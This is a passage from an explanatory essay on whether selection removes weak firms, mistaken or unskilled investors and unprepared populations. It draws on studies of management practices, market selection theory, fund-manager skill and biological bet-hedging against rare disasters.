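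Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year in the plants that adopted the practices, as quality and efficiency improved and inventories shrank. In a 2011 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated the gain at 11 per cent, so its exact size is less certain than its direction. Within three years, the treated firms had also opened more plants, so better management led to growth, as it must for selection to work.

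The researchers concluded that the firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because many of them did not know that the practices existed or what effect they would have. Competition could still have spread the practices if well-run firms had expanded and taken the others' customers, but the researchers found that limits on managers' time restricted firms' growth. For example, a family firm that gives senior posts only to relatives may have to wait until a relative is free before it can open another plant. The researchers also found that barriers to entry protected badly run firms from newcomers.

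Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The plants that had received the advice had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, and the firms' most common explanations included changes of manager and directors' lack of time. But these plants still had much better management practices than the control plants, and the study found that they still performed better too.

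If the practices lapsed at a constant rate, the plants lost about 7 per cent of them each year. The rule for traits that firms sometimes drop implies that a practice lapsing at this rate can spread by copying alone only if it makes firms grow at least 7 or 8 per cent a year faster.

Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study, so the practices had some heredity, mostly within firms. When firms copy each other this little, good management can spread only about as fast as well-managed firms grow, and in this industry directors' time limited that growth.

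The physical evidence of lasting gains is weaker. Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trial gives a 26.7 per cent rise in looms per employee, but Bloom and colleagues report that neither the increase in looms nor the fall in workers was statistically significant. With only 17 firms, even a large effect can be hard to distinguish from chance.

### What keeps weak firms alive

Cheap credit can keep a weak firm in business without improving it. Hsieh and Klenow give the example of two firms with identical technology. One has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank, while the other has to pay the high rates of informal lenders. The first firm can keep using capital for work that earns very little. In their data, state-owned Chinese plants had revenue productivity 41 per cent lower than private domestic ones, as one would expect if subsidies kept unprofitable plants open.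 But ownership explains only a little over 5 per cent of the variance in revenue productivity in China, and less than 1 per cent in India. Ownership, age, size and region together explain less than 10 per cent in China and less than 5 per cent in India, so most of the variance has other causes.

Economists call a firm a "zombie" if its profits have not covered the interest on its debts for several years but lenders keep it going. Suppose a firm owes $100 million and earns $4 million a year before interest. At an interest rate of 6 per cent it loses $2 million a year, and at 3 per cent it makes a profit of $1 million. A bank may offer the lower rate because a bankruptcy would force it to record a loss on the loan. The firm then keeps workers and customers that better firms could have taken, which slows those firms' growth. The difference in growth rates between good and bad firms, s, shrinks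 even though the difference in their competence has not changed.

Regulation can have a similar effect. Hsieh and Klenow cite a 1998 McKinsey Global Institute report on Brazilian retailing, which found that labour rules raised wage costs for supermarkets but not for informal shops. The informal shops were less productive but held a large share of the market. A legal monopoly protects a firm more directly. It may let the firm limit output and charge high prices, and the firm will then look highly productive if productivity is measured by revenue.

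*Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2020) found that businesses' growth in the United States also responds less to their productivity than it did in the 1980s. Workers therefore move more slowly from less productive businesses to more productive ones.

Strong competition tends to go with good management. In a survey of manufacturers in four countries, Bloom and Van Reenen found in 2007 that poor management was more common where competition was weak, and also in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son. Competition could produce this link through selection, by closing badly run firms, or through learning, by pushing their managers to improve. Evidence from American ready-mixed concrete plants favours learning. Plants in more competitive markets are more productive, but those markets do not appear to close more of the weak plants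 or shift more business to the strong ones. A concrete producer that loses an order to a cheaper rival learns quickly that its costs are too high, but a firm cannot learn so quickly from competition whether a twenty-year strategy is working.

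## Do markets remove investors who are wrong or unskilled?

Selection should work better among investors than among manufacturers. A firm that weaves better cloth must still hire managers and build plants before it grows, but an investor who bets correctly has more money to bet the next day. Nobody has to copy her, because she keeps her beliefs from one bet to the next and her share of the market grows with her winnings. In 1964 Paul Cootner used this argument to explain why share prices should end up close to their true values. People who forecast well would accumulate wealth, and their forecasts would then have more influence on the price. Decades later, economists proved versions of this claim under several conditions.

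### How bets move wealth

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates the process with a market in which either A or B happens each day. One security pays a dollar if A happens, and another pays a dollar if B happens. Each trader saves the same fraction of her wealth and divides her savings between the two securities in proportion to the probabilities she assigns to A and B, which makes her wealth grow fastest if those probabilities are right. The price of each security then equals the average probability that traders assign to its event, weighted by their wealth.

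Suppose A happens on 60 per cent of days and B on the rest. One trader believes this, another thinks each is equally likely, and they start with equal wealth, so the security that pays if A happens costs 55 cents. If A happens, the accurate trader's share of wealth rises by a factor of 0.60/0.55, from 50 to 54.5 per cent. If B happens, it falls to 44.4 per cent. Her share falls on four days in ten, but its log-odds rise by an average of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 a day.

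That average is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the other trader's beliefs. In general,

I = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the true probability of each outcome, q is the probability a trader gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. It is zero if the trader is exactly right and positive otherwise. In a contest with a perfectly accurate rival, relative entropy is the selection strength s. By the 9.2/s rule, the accurate trader would go from 1 to 99 per cent of the wealth in about 460 days.

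The formula for updating the traders' shares is the same as Bayes' rule, which statisticians use to revise the probabilities of competing hypotheses. Each trader's share corresponds to the probability that her view is correct. The price therefore changes as a single careful statistician's opinion would, even if no trader ever changes her mind.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that accurate traders win in one class of economies, and Blume and Easley extended the result in 2006. Markets must be complete, meaning that traders can bet on or against every possible outcome. The economy must also be bounded, so that total output neither grows without limit nor shrinks to nothing, and traders must be equally patient. A trader whose beliefs are further from the truth than a rival's, measured by relative entropy, then eventually loses almost all their wealth. Prices converge to the correct values if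 some trader has correct beliefs, and otherwise come to reflect the errors of the trader closest to the truth. Two traders who are equally wrong in different directions can both survive, with each holding nearly all the wealth from time to time and prices swinging between their opinions.

If patience differs, survival depends on an index that combines it with accuracy:

survival index = ln β − I

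The discount factor β is the weight a trader gives to well-being in the next period relative to the present. A trader's index is the natural logarithm of β minus the relative entropy, which measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. Suppose one trader knows that a coin is fair and has a β of 0.95, while another thinks it lands heads 57 per cent of the time and has a β of 0.96. Their indices are about −0.0513 and −0.0507. The trader who is right about the coin vanishes because the other's β, which is higher by 0.01, outweighs a seven-point error in belief.

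A trader who learns the truth may still not survive if another trader learns it faster. Blume and Easley consider traders who start with different theories and update them correctly. If one trader's theory has an extra unknown quantity to estimate, she learns more slowly, and the ratio of her wealth to the other trader's falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the ratio would be about a hundredth of its starting value, even though the two traders' forecasts would by then be almost identical.

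### Wrong investors who survive

When markets are incomplete, an accurate investor may have no way to bet against a mistaken one. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two investors can buy only a single asset. The asset doubles their money each period, but one investor believes it triples it. He saves more because he expects a better return, and the other investor cannot sell him a bet that would expose his mistake. They begin with equal wealth, but by the tenth period the investor with correct beliefs has only about 2.5 per cent of the total. The example is contrived, as they acknowledge, but an investor can gain wealth by saving more because of a mistaken belief even if the numbers are different.

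Growth also weakens the result. In a growing economy, people who dislike uneven consumption want to spend some of their future riches now, so they save less. Economists usually describe this attitude with the same coefficient as risk aversion. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, raising the coefficient from one to two lowers the survival index by 0.02 a year. The error in the earlier example, mistaking a 60 per cent chance for 50 per cent, lowers the index by the same amount if the traders make one such bet a year.

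In work published in 2020, Jaroslav Borovička studied investors whose attitude to risk is separate from their willingness to postpone consumption. He found that when two such investors have different beliefs, both may survive, or either may take over the market, even the one whose beliefs are less accurate. An investor who thinks she has found a bargain may save more to exploit it, and the extra saving can outweigh her losses from bad bets.

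Some unusual preferences can hurt an investor's chances of survival. Scott Condie studied investors who don't trust any single set of probabilities and choose the portfolio that does best in the worst case they consider possible. If the economy as a whole carries risk, they lose out to investors with correct beliefs, because they either refuse to hold that risk and miss the reward for it or hold it as if the worst case were true.

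Another argument, suggested by J. Bradford De Long and colleagues in 1991, is that mistaken investors might survive as a group through luck. Overconfident investors might take more risk and earn higher average returns, so that a lucky few would keep the group rich even as most of them failed. Blume and Easley reply that this works only if the number of investors is infinite. Suppose 1,000 people each repeatedly bet all their money on their own coin, which lands heads 60 per cent of the time and doubles the money when it does. After ten tosses, about six people still have money, each with 1,024 times their original wealth, so the group has about six times what it started with. After twenty tosses, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that anyone has money left. The group's wealth grows at first because its average return is high, but survival depends on the average growth of the logarithm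 of wealth.

### Decades or millennia

The theorem describes what happens eventually, which may take a very long time for a single market index. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) modelled investors who misjudge the economy's average growth rate. These investors vanish if everyone has the same preferences, but with realistic values he found the process "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can dominate.

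A rough calculation shows how slow selection is in such a case. Suppose shares have a yearly standard deviation of 16 per cent, and an investor overestimates their average return by two percentage points. If she and an accurate rival both try to make their wealth grow as fast as possible, she falls behind by an average of (0.02/0.16)²/2, or about 0.8 per cent a year. At that rate, her share of their combined wealth would take nearly 600 years to fall from half to 1 per cent. After fifty years, she would have about a one-in-three chance of being ahead.

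Selection is much faster if investors make many separate mistakes. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, calculated that an investor who misjudges the expected returns of many assets by 20 per cent loses almost 95 per cent of his wealth in about 25 years, or about 12 per cent a year. Errors about independent risks add up, so fifteen mistakes like the one above would have nearly the same effect. Someone who keeps picking the wrong shares can therefore lose wealth quickly, while someone who is wrong about a single large question, such as how fast the economy will grow, is barely affected.

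Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) worked out in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* how survival time depends on the size of an error. They measure an investor's performance by regret, which is how far the logarithm of her wealth falls short of what the best fixed portfolio, chosen with hindsight, would have produced. Apart from a constant for starting wealth, the logarithm of the ratio between two investors' wealth equals the difference in their regret. An investor therefore survives only if her regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some fixed amount.

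A market can drive out even an investor whose regret per round becomes negligible, because total regret may still grow. This can happen to "no-regret" algorithms, which computer scientists designed to learn without assumptions about how the world works. Their total regret may grow, for example, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. A Bayesian investor who starts with a short list of theories, one of them correct, has total regret that stays below a constant on average, so she drives the algorithm out of the market. If the correct theory is not on her list, she settles on the closest one, her total regret grows steadily, and the algorithm drives her out.

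Her error, ε, is the largest gap between the probability she gives any event and its true probability. Easley and colleagues show that the relative entropy is at least 2ε². They define survival time as the number of rounds until her expected share falls below half. It is at most of the order of 1/ε² against a competitor with constant regret, 1/ε³ if the competitor's regret grows like a logarithm, and 1/ε⁴ if it grows like a square root. Leaving out the constants, an error of one percentage point gives limits of 10,000, one million and 100 million rounds.

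How many years those figures represent depends on how often bets pay off. With one round per trading day, 10,000 rounds take about 40 years. A trading program that completes thousands of rounds a day could finish them within a week, while someone whose forecasts are settled once a year would need 10,000 years. Halving the error makes each period four, eight or sixteen times longer, so selection removes large errors first and takes much longer to remove small ones.

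In one of their simulations, an outcome had a true probability of 70 per cent, and the Bayesian's closest theory put it at 80. She competed against a no-regret algorithm whose options included the correct value. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time, because she settled on her theory quickly while the algorithm was still experimenting. In the second half of the million-round simulation, the algorithm held nearly all the wealth almost all the time.

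An investor with no view of her own can avoid selection altogether. If she divides her money among the securities in proportion to their prices, her share of the market's wealth stays the same whatever happens. Ordinary savers can come close to this with an index fund, which buys the whole market. Innocenti and Rozzi (2026), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, found that following the crowd can help even people who have their own information. In their simulations, some agents interpreted each new signal so as to keep their belief close to the population's average. These conformists became the largest group in every setting, because selection had removed enough inaccurate agents to keep the average near the truth. Other types survived too, partly because new agents of random types replaced those who left the market.

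### Forty-four years of evidence

Clients choosing a fund manager see her returns but not her beliefs, and those returns depend heavily on luck. The usual measure of performance is the information ratio (IR), the average yearly return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A manager who beats the benchmark by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points, has an IR of 0.3.

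Over T years, luck in the average shrinks with the square root of T. If α is the true yearly advantage and σ its standard deviation, the average has a standard error of σ/√T. Dividing α by this gives the expected t-statistic, the number of standard errors that separate the manager from zero skill:

t = α√T/σ = IR × √T

and therefore

T = (t/IR)²

Researchers commonly require a t-statistic of 2. With an information ratio (IR) of 0.3, reaching it takes (2/0.3)², or about 44 years, which is longer than most careers. An IR of 0.5 takes 16 years, and an IR of 0.1 takes 400. Using monthly or daily figures doesn't shorten the wait, because dividing the same period more finely adds no information about the average.

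Forty-four years is also optimistic, because a manager with an IR of 0.3 has only an even chance of reaching a t of 2 by then. Raising that chance to about 84 per cent takes 100 years. If 3,000 managers have no skill, about 70 of them will still reach a t of 2 by luck. A client who picks the best record from a long list should therefore require a higher t, which takes even longer to reach.

Skill is easier to detect when an investor makes more independent decisions. A trader who wins 52 per cent of her even-money bets needs about 2,500 bets to reach a t-statistic of 2. At ten bets a day, that takes a year of trading, but at one a month it takes more than 200 years. Skill at choices that take years to pay off is therefore the hardest kind to recognise from results, even in a market that records every result precisely.

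### Fund managers and day traders

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French studied the returns of more than 3,000 American stock funds from 1984 to 2006. As a group, the funds roughly matched the market before costs and trailed it by about one percentage point a year after costs. Some managers could still have been good and others bad, so Fama and French simulated 10,000 histories in which nobody had any skill and compared the spread of results with the actual spread.

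Few of the real funds did well enough after costs to suggest that their managers could earn back what they charged. Before costs, the best funds did better than luck would explain, and the worst did worse. This pattern was consistent with true skill varying across managers with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. On that estimate, about one manager in six is at least 1.25 points better than average. If the results of a manager who is 1.25 points better have a standard deviation of 5 points a year, her information ratio (IR) is 0.25, and an investor would need 64 years of results to reach a t-statistic of 2.

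S&P Dow Jones Indices, which regularly compares active funds with its benchmarks, found that about 65 per cent of active American funds investing in large companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2024, and about 90 per cent did over the fifteen years to the end of 2024. The share rises with time because costs recur every year while good and bad luck partly cancel. If costs put a fund one percentage point a year behind the market on average, and its yearly results vary around that with a standard deviation of 5 points, it will trail in 58 per cent of single years and 78 per cent of fifteen-year periods.

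Savers have moved their money in response, but slowly. Vanguard opened the first index fund for the general public in 1976. According to the research company Morningstar, American index funds overtook active funds in total assets only at the end of 2023. That took 47 years, even though the difference in cost was public and almost certain.

Day traders, who buy and sell the same shares within a day, get much faster feedback. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), by Brad Barber, Yi-Tsung Lee, Yu-Jane Liu and Terrance Odean, uses the complete records of every trader in Taiwan. It ranks day traders from 1992 to 2006 by one year's results and follows them into the next. The top 500 then earned an average of 0.38 per cent a day after costs, while those at the bottom lost 0.29 per cent a day. So some day traders had skill, and one year of results was enough to detect it. But fewer than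 1 per cent of day traders could reliably make money after costs.

In *Learning, Fast or Slow* (2020), Barber and his colleagues found that unprofitable day traders were more likely to quit. But traders with a history of losses still accounted for 74 per cent of day trading, and 97 per cent of day traders were likely to lose money in future. Selection was removing bad traders, but too slowly to leave a population of good ones. This could be because day trading doesn't meet two assumptions of the market selection theorem. The theorem assumes a fixed set of traders, but new day traders keep arriving without the skill of the successful ones. It also assumes that losses are permanent, but a person with a salary can lose his stake and bring another one next year.

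### Why skill might not show up in returns

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Jonathan Berk and Richard Green explained the poor results of active funds differently. In their model, managers differ in skill, but each has a limited number of good ideas. A manager with $100 million can put all of it into her best ideas. With $10 billion, she also has to use weaker ones, and her own purchases push up the prices she pays. Investors watch past returns and move money to managers who seem good until they expect no further gain from doing so.

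Suppose one manager can beat the market by 4 per cent a year with a very small fund, another can beat it by 2 per cent, and each loses 0.1 percentage points of that advantage for every $100 million she manages. Both charge 1 per cent. Investors will add money to the first fund until it holds $3 billion and to the second until it holds $1 billion. At those sizes each manager beats the market by exactly her fee, so clients of both get the market return. The better manager's skill earns her $30 million a year in fees, compared with $10 million for the other. Managers may therefore be skilled even if their clients don't beat the market, or do so only for a while. When Berk and Green fitted this model to data on flows and fund closures, they estimated that about 80 per cent of managers had enough skill to cover their fees.

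The model predicts that clients get the market return after costs, and Fama and French found about a percentage point less. The dispute is partly about the benchmark. Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argued in 2015 that funds should be judged against index funds that savers could actually have bought, and by that comparison the average shortfall is close to zero. They measured skill as a fund's excess return before fees multiplied by its size, and found that the average fund extracted about $3.2 million a year from the market. Differences in this measure between funds lasted for up to ten years, and better funds attracted more money.

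If they are right, selection among managers works better than returns to clients suggest, because skilled managers end up with more money to invest. Investors can move some money after each good year without waiting for a t of 2, and on average they will be right to do so if they allow properly for luck. But it still takes 44 years to distinguish a manager with an IR of 0.3 from a lucky one, so many large funds probably owe part of their size to luck that their clients could not have recognised at the time.

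## Can selection prepare a population for rare disasters?

A fund manager may need 44 years of results to show that she has skill, but she at least gets results every year. Preparing a firm for a once-a-century flood costs money every year, and in most careers no such flood comes to repay it. Selection can still favour preparation, because a firm destroyed by a flood leaves no successors.

### Why the average misleads

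Suppose a disaster comes one year in ten. Bold firms grow by 10 per cent in an ordinary year and lose 70 per cent of their business in a disaster. Cautious firms grow by 2 per cent and lose 10 per cent. Average growth is 2 per cent a year for bold firms and 0.8 per cent for cautious ones.

But growth compounds. Over ten years with one disaster, a bold firm's size changes by a factor of 1.10⁹ × 0.30, or 0.71, and a cautious firm's by 1.02⁹ × 0.90, or 1.08, whichever year the disaster comes. After a century with ten disasters, $100 million of business shrinks to about $3 million at a bold firm and grows to just over $200 million at a cautious one.

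The geometric mean gives the right comparison:

G = A^(1−p) × B^p

where p is the probability of a disaster in any year, A is the growth factor in an ordinary year and B is the growth factor in a disaster year. G is 0.966 for the bold firms and 1.007 for the cautious ones. Its logarithm is the average growth in the logarithm of size, the same quantity that determines which investors survive in a betting market. The two logarithms differ by 0.042, so by the 9.2/s rule caution would need about 220 years to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of the industry's business. Over shorter periods boldness often looks better. After twenty years, a bold firm still has a 39 per cent chance of being ahead of a cautious one.

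A single year of total loss brings the geometric mean to zero. If a family of organisms doubles every year for 99 years and leaves no offspring in the hundredth, the arithmetic mean of its yearly growth factors is 1.98, but it is extinct. *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* (Haaland and Botero, 2019) uses this point to explain why the arithmetic mean gives the false impression that rare extremes hardly matter.

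In biology, bet-hedging means giving up some average success to reduce the damage of bad years. Every member of a population can play safe, as the cautious firms do, or a parent can produce offspring of different kinds, so that some of them suit whatever conditions come. *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging* (Libby and Ratcliff, 2019) describes how desert annuals, plants that live for a single season, produce this variety by delaying the germination of some of their seeds. Suppose that each seed that germinates yields five new seeds in a good year and none in a drought, that droughts come one year in ten, and that waiting seeds survive in the soil. If all of a plant's seeds germinate, the average yield is 4.5 per seed, but the line ends in the first drought. If a tenth of the seeds wait, the average drops to 4.15, but the line survives the drought and multiplies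 by 4.6 in each good year.

The ordinary average is the right measure when each disaster strikes only a few members. If there are many bold firms of similar size and a tenth of them suffer a local disaster each year, their combined business grows by about 2 per cent a year, so selection favours boldness. Haaland and Botero found the same contrast when they simulated 5,000 birds nesting in riverside reeds. A nest near the ground is safer from predators, but a flood destroys it. The population usually evolved to nest above the flood line when floods hit every nest and the birds bred only once or twice in their lives. It evolved to nest on the ground when floods were local or the birds had many broods.

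### How rare can the disaster be?

Selection can respond to a disaster that almost no individual experiences, if the disaster strikes individuals one at a time. In *Risk management in biological evolution*, Wagner (2003) imagines a population with 100,000 organisms of each of two types. Each year, the disaster kills one in 1,000 of the unprotected type and one in 10,000 of the protected type. A family line may go more than a thousand years without such a death, but the population has about 110 every year, 100 of them among the unprotected. Protection spreads if it reduces deaths by more than it reduces births. But its advantage is at most 0.0009 a year, so by the 9.2/s rule it would take about 10,000 years to spread.

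A change that affects the whole population at once, such as a new climate or a financial panic, provides far fewer trials. King and Masel (2007), in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, worked out when a finite population will evolve a hedge against such a change. Their approximate conditions are

sN > log R

θN > √R

N is the population size, and θ is the rate at which the rare environment occurs, in events per generation. The advantage s applies only in the rare environment. R measures how strongly selection favours the hedge. It is the chance that a single hedger's descendants take over a population of non-hedgers, divided by the chance of the reverse. If mutations in the two directions are equally common, a population with an R of 100 spends about 100 times as long with the hedge as without it.

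The first condition requires the advantage to be large enough to overcome drift. The second requires enough disasters within roughly N generations, the time in which drift alone would settle which type remains. The expected number of disasters in that time is θN, which must be at least ten when R is 100.

The following cases take the logarithm as natural and set s at 0.5, which is a very large advantage.

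| Population | N | Rare event | sN | θN | Largest R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes | 10 million | once in 100,000 generations | 5 million | 100 | about 10,000 |
| Large industry | 5,000 firms | once in 100 generations | 2,500 | 50 | about 2,500 |
| Small industry | 10 firms | once in 100 generations | 5 | 0.1 | below 1 |

With ten firms, chance will probably settle the industry's habits long before the disaster comes. A larger advantage, s, would not help, because the second condition does not depend on it. For an R of 100, ten firms would need a disaster in every generation.

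If 7.5 per cent of firms fail each year, a firm lasts about 13 years on average, so 100 generations of firms take 1,300 years. A once-a-century flood then comes every seven or eight generations. That raises θN to about 1.3 for the ten firms, but the largest possible R is still less than 2, so selection would do little better than chance.

Applying these conditions to firms is only an analogy, and it probably overstates how well selection can prepare them for rare disasters. King and Masel assume that mutations are so rare that one type takes over before the next mutation appears. Firms change their habits much more often. The Indian weaving plants, for example, dropped about 7 per cent of their new management practices each year. A line of bacteria can also hedge by producing one protected cell in a million, at almost no loss to the line, whereas a firm that sets aside a millionth of its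 money has no useful protection. Even among microbes, *Evolution of stochastic switching rates in asymmetric fitness landscapes*, a 2009 genetics paper, shows that selection usually works against random switching when being the wrong type does much more harm in one environment than in the other, unless selection is very strong. Rare disasters tend to involve this kind of unequal harm.

A recent model seems to show the opposite, with small populations evolving more caution than large ones. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulates organisms of two types. The fast type multiplies quickly in good times and dies quickly in bad ones, while the hardy type barely multiplies but rarely dies. Each parent passes on a strategy, the share of its offspring that will be fast. A population grows fastest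 if about 80 per cent are fast, and is least likely to go extinct if almost none are. Large populations evolved towards 80 per cent, while populations of about 100 evolved a lower share.

This does not contradict King and Masel, for two reasons. First, the environment changed about as often as a fast organism reproduced, so bad times were common. Second, whenever a population died out, the researchers started another and averaged over all of them. Cautious populations lasted longer, so they counted for more in the average. A small industry could benefit in the same way only if new industries kept replacing those that had collapsed.

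### Bacteria, lizards and seeds

The best direct evidence that hedging can evolve comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) grew twelve lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, alternating them between still and shaken broth. Each round lasted until cells appeared whose colonies looked different from those of their immediate ancestor. The researchers then started the next round from one colony of the new kind and discarded everything else, so the most common type never survived a round, however well it grew.

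In two of the twelve lines, a bacterium evolved that switched at random between having an outer capsule and having none. It formed two kinds of colony, so it could always supply one that differed from the last founder. Both switching lines persisted for another seven rounds, until the experiment ended. When the researchers repeated the procedure on one of the switchers but ignored the colony types it produced by switching, new mutants drove it to extinction every time. The switcher had therefore survived by hedging rather than by growing faster than its rivals.

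That switcher differed from its original ancestor by nine mutations. The last one caused the switching, but it raised fitness only in bacteria that already had the earlier ones. When the researchers repeated a round, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts from the switcher's immediate ancestor and in none of 138 from the original ancestor. Even this simple hedge depended on a line surviving long enough for one mutation to build on another, and firms may lack that kind of inheritance.

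The experiment shows that a process without foresight can produce a hedge, but it provides little evidence about rare events, since the environment changed every round. Founding each round from a single colony also removed most of the disadvantage of hedging. Beaumont and colleagues note that faster-growing bacteria would otherwise have eliminated the switcher. A 2011 review, *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, calls their explanation of why switching evolved "not proven", because testing it properly would take an almost impossible number of experiments.

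Hurricanes provide evidence about rarer events. In 2017 Colin Donihue and colleagues had just measured anole lizards on two small islands in the Turks and Caicos when Hurricanes Irma and Maria struck. They returned within weeks, and reported in 2018 that the lizards still there had, on average, larger toe pads, longer front legs and shorter thighs than those measured before. When they aimed a leaf blower at lizards on a pole, the animals held on with their front legs while the wind caught their hind legs, which would explain why long thighs were a disadvantage. The researchers compared two samples and did not follow individual lizards, so they had to infer from the averages which kinds of lizard had died.

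A lasting change must also be inherited, and in 2020 Donihue's team reported that toe pads were still large in the next generation. The team also found that, both across 12 island populations of one anole species and across 188 anole species, lizards from places with more hurricanes over the previous seventy years tended to have larger toe pads. The before-and-after measurements make selection by storms a plausible explanation, though hurricane-prone places may differ in other ways. Larger toe pads protect every lizard that has them, so this is evidence for safe traits, not for varied offspring.

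Desert seeds are the standard example of varied offspring in nature. In 2007 Lawrence Venable compared species of annual plants in the Sonoran Desert using long-term records, and found that a smaller fraction of seeds germinated in species whose success varied more from year to year, as the theory predicts. But bad years are fairly common in deserts, so this is evidence of hedging against frequent losses rather than rare disasters.

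Hedging is hard to prove because its benefit appears only over many generations. Andrew Simons's 2011 review, *Modes of response to environmental change and the elusive empirical evidence for bet hedging*, sorts the evidence into six grades, from describing a trait that might be a hedge to showing that the amount of hedging matches what theory predicts. The fifth grade requires an experiment in which the trait raises geometric mean fitness in a changing environment.

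The lower grades of evidence are much easier to reach. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* (2021) graded its own evidence that fruit flies hedge by varying in their attraction to light. Flies from Finland and Kenya kept different amounts of variation in the laboratory, which suggests that the variation has a genetic basis. But the study claimed only the three lowest grades, because it had not measured how the differences affect the flies' survival or reproduction. Other candidates fail at a lower grade. Killifish whose eggs wait out the dry season in mud looked like good hedgers, but another 2021 study found, as its title puts it, that *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*.

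### Protection decays in quiet periods

Between disasters, protection has no benefit, and members that lose it do slightly better than those that keep it, so the protected share of the population falls until the next disaster. Joanna Masel, Oliver King and Heather Maughan studied this in 2007 with a model in which occasional changes kill everyone who has lost an ability. They found that the time a population takes to lose the ability depends mainly on how often mutations destroy it and how much of a disadvantage it is to keep. A larger population keeps it only a little longer, because the time grows with the logarithm of population size.

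Wagner applies similar reasoning to *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, and its ability to feed on the sugar ribose. Keeping this ability slows growth by 1 to 2 per cent when other food is available. He calculates that the ability would take about 2,800 generations to disappear from a population of 30 million cells. If it slowed growth by 1 per cent, a population ten times as large would keep it for only about 230 more generations. If ribose became the only food every 2,500 generations, perhaps only a dozen or two of the 30 million cells would still have the ability, but they could rebuild the population.

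Abilities that don't reduce fitness last much longer. Wagner cites a laboratory study in which 100 populations of *E. coli* grew on rich food for 1,000 generations. By the end, only about 3 per cent of the lines with normal mutation rates had any detectable damage to their ability to digest or make particular substances. Protection can also outlast its original purpose if it acquires another. In one experiment, bacteria kept a gene for antibiotic resistance for more than 10,000 generations without the antibiotic, even though the gene initially reduced their fitness, because a later mutation had offset much of that reduction and made losing the gene harmful.

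A firm's precautions decay much faster if nobody renews them. Suppose that 1,000 firms all have a flood plan, and 7 per cent of the remaining plans lapse each year, as the weavers' practices did. About 25 plans are left after fifty years, and about one after 95. Almost no firm would then be prepared for a once-a-century flood, unless people remembered the last one and insisted on keeping the plans. If the plan were also useful in ordinary years, for instance by reducing losses from burst pipes, managers would have a reason to maintain it.

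Competition can remove protection faster than neglect does. In Haaland and Botero's model, a bird nesting just above the flood line raises 60 per cent as many chicks in a dry season as a bird nesting on the ground. If one ground-nester appeared among 5,000 high-nesters, its descendants would make up half the population after about 17 dry seasons. In the simulations, nest height changed in smaller steps, so the takeover was slower. Still, when floods came only once in twenty seasons on average and struck every nest, low-nesters often replaced the high-nesters between floods, and the next floods wiped out the whole population.

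Libby and Ratcliff found a similar problem in simulated microbes. Each microbe was type A or type B, and each disaster killed every microbe of one type. Lines whose offspring changed type at least 10 per cent of the time almost always survived 100,000 rounds, while lines that changed type no more than 2.5 per cent of the time always died out eventually. But disasters often killed the same type several times in a row, and frequent switchers then kept producing offspring of the type about to be killed. Slow switchers therefore displaced them, so the lines that would have survived were already gone when a disaster killed the other type.

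### When a disaster strikes everyone

Selection can prepare a population for a disaster only if the survivors differ, on average, from those killed. A disaster that reaches everyone can meet this condition, and it then strongly favours hedging. In *Courting disaster*, Ratcliff, Hawthorne and Libby (2014) simulated a million organisms of two types that were equally successful except that each disaster killed one type. They varied how many organisms each disaster reached. Lines that changed type in every generation always had members of both types, so some survived. Lines that switched slowly usually survived local disasters because some of their members lived elsewhere, so fast switching gave the greatest advantage when a single disaster reached the entire population.

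If a disaster kills every member of a population, selection can act only on a larger set of populations, some of which escape. Wagner shows that almost all the surviving populations will eventually include protected members, even if protection has drawbacks. But this can take a very long time. Suppose an unprotected population dies out once in 1,000 years on average and a protected one once in 10,000. If half the populations start out protected, about 71 per cent of the survivors will be protected after 1,000 years. If a disaster strikes every population at once, no unaffected populations are left for comparison.

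Competence can make a rare disaster more likely to kill everyone, because people who reason well from the same information tend to reach the same answer. Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, gives the example of two ferries, one sound and one leaking. Every rational passenger boards the sound ferry, while careless passengers end up on both. If the sound ferry sinks in a freak accident and the leaking one gets across, only the careless passengers on the leaking ferry survive.

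In his model, firms repeatedly choose between technologies A and B, and in each round one technology destroys the firms that chose it. Suppose A is safe nine times in ten and B is safe the rest of the time. A rational firm always chooses A, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of surviving a round. But this means all the rational firms fail together the first time A fails, and the chance that any of them survive twenty rounds is 12 per cent. In another group, each firm independently chooses A nine times in ten and B otherwise. Each has only an 82 per cent chance of surviving a round, but some of the group survive no matter which technology fails.

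Kuhle shows that the same thing can happen to fund managers who hold diversified portfolios. Each minimises the chance of a ruinous loss by holding a little of every asset, so they all hold the same portfolio. A deep enough fall in the market closes all their funds. Managers who each put everything into one randomly chosen asset fail more often, but some of them hold an asset that does well in the crash.

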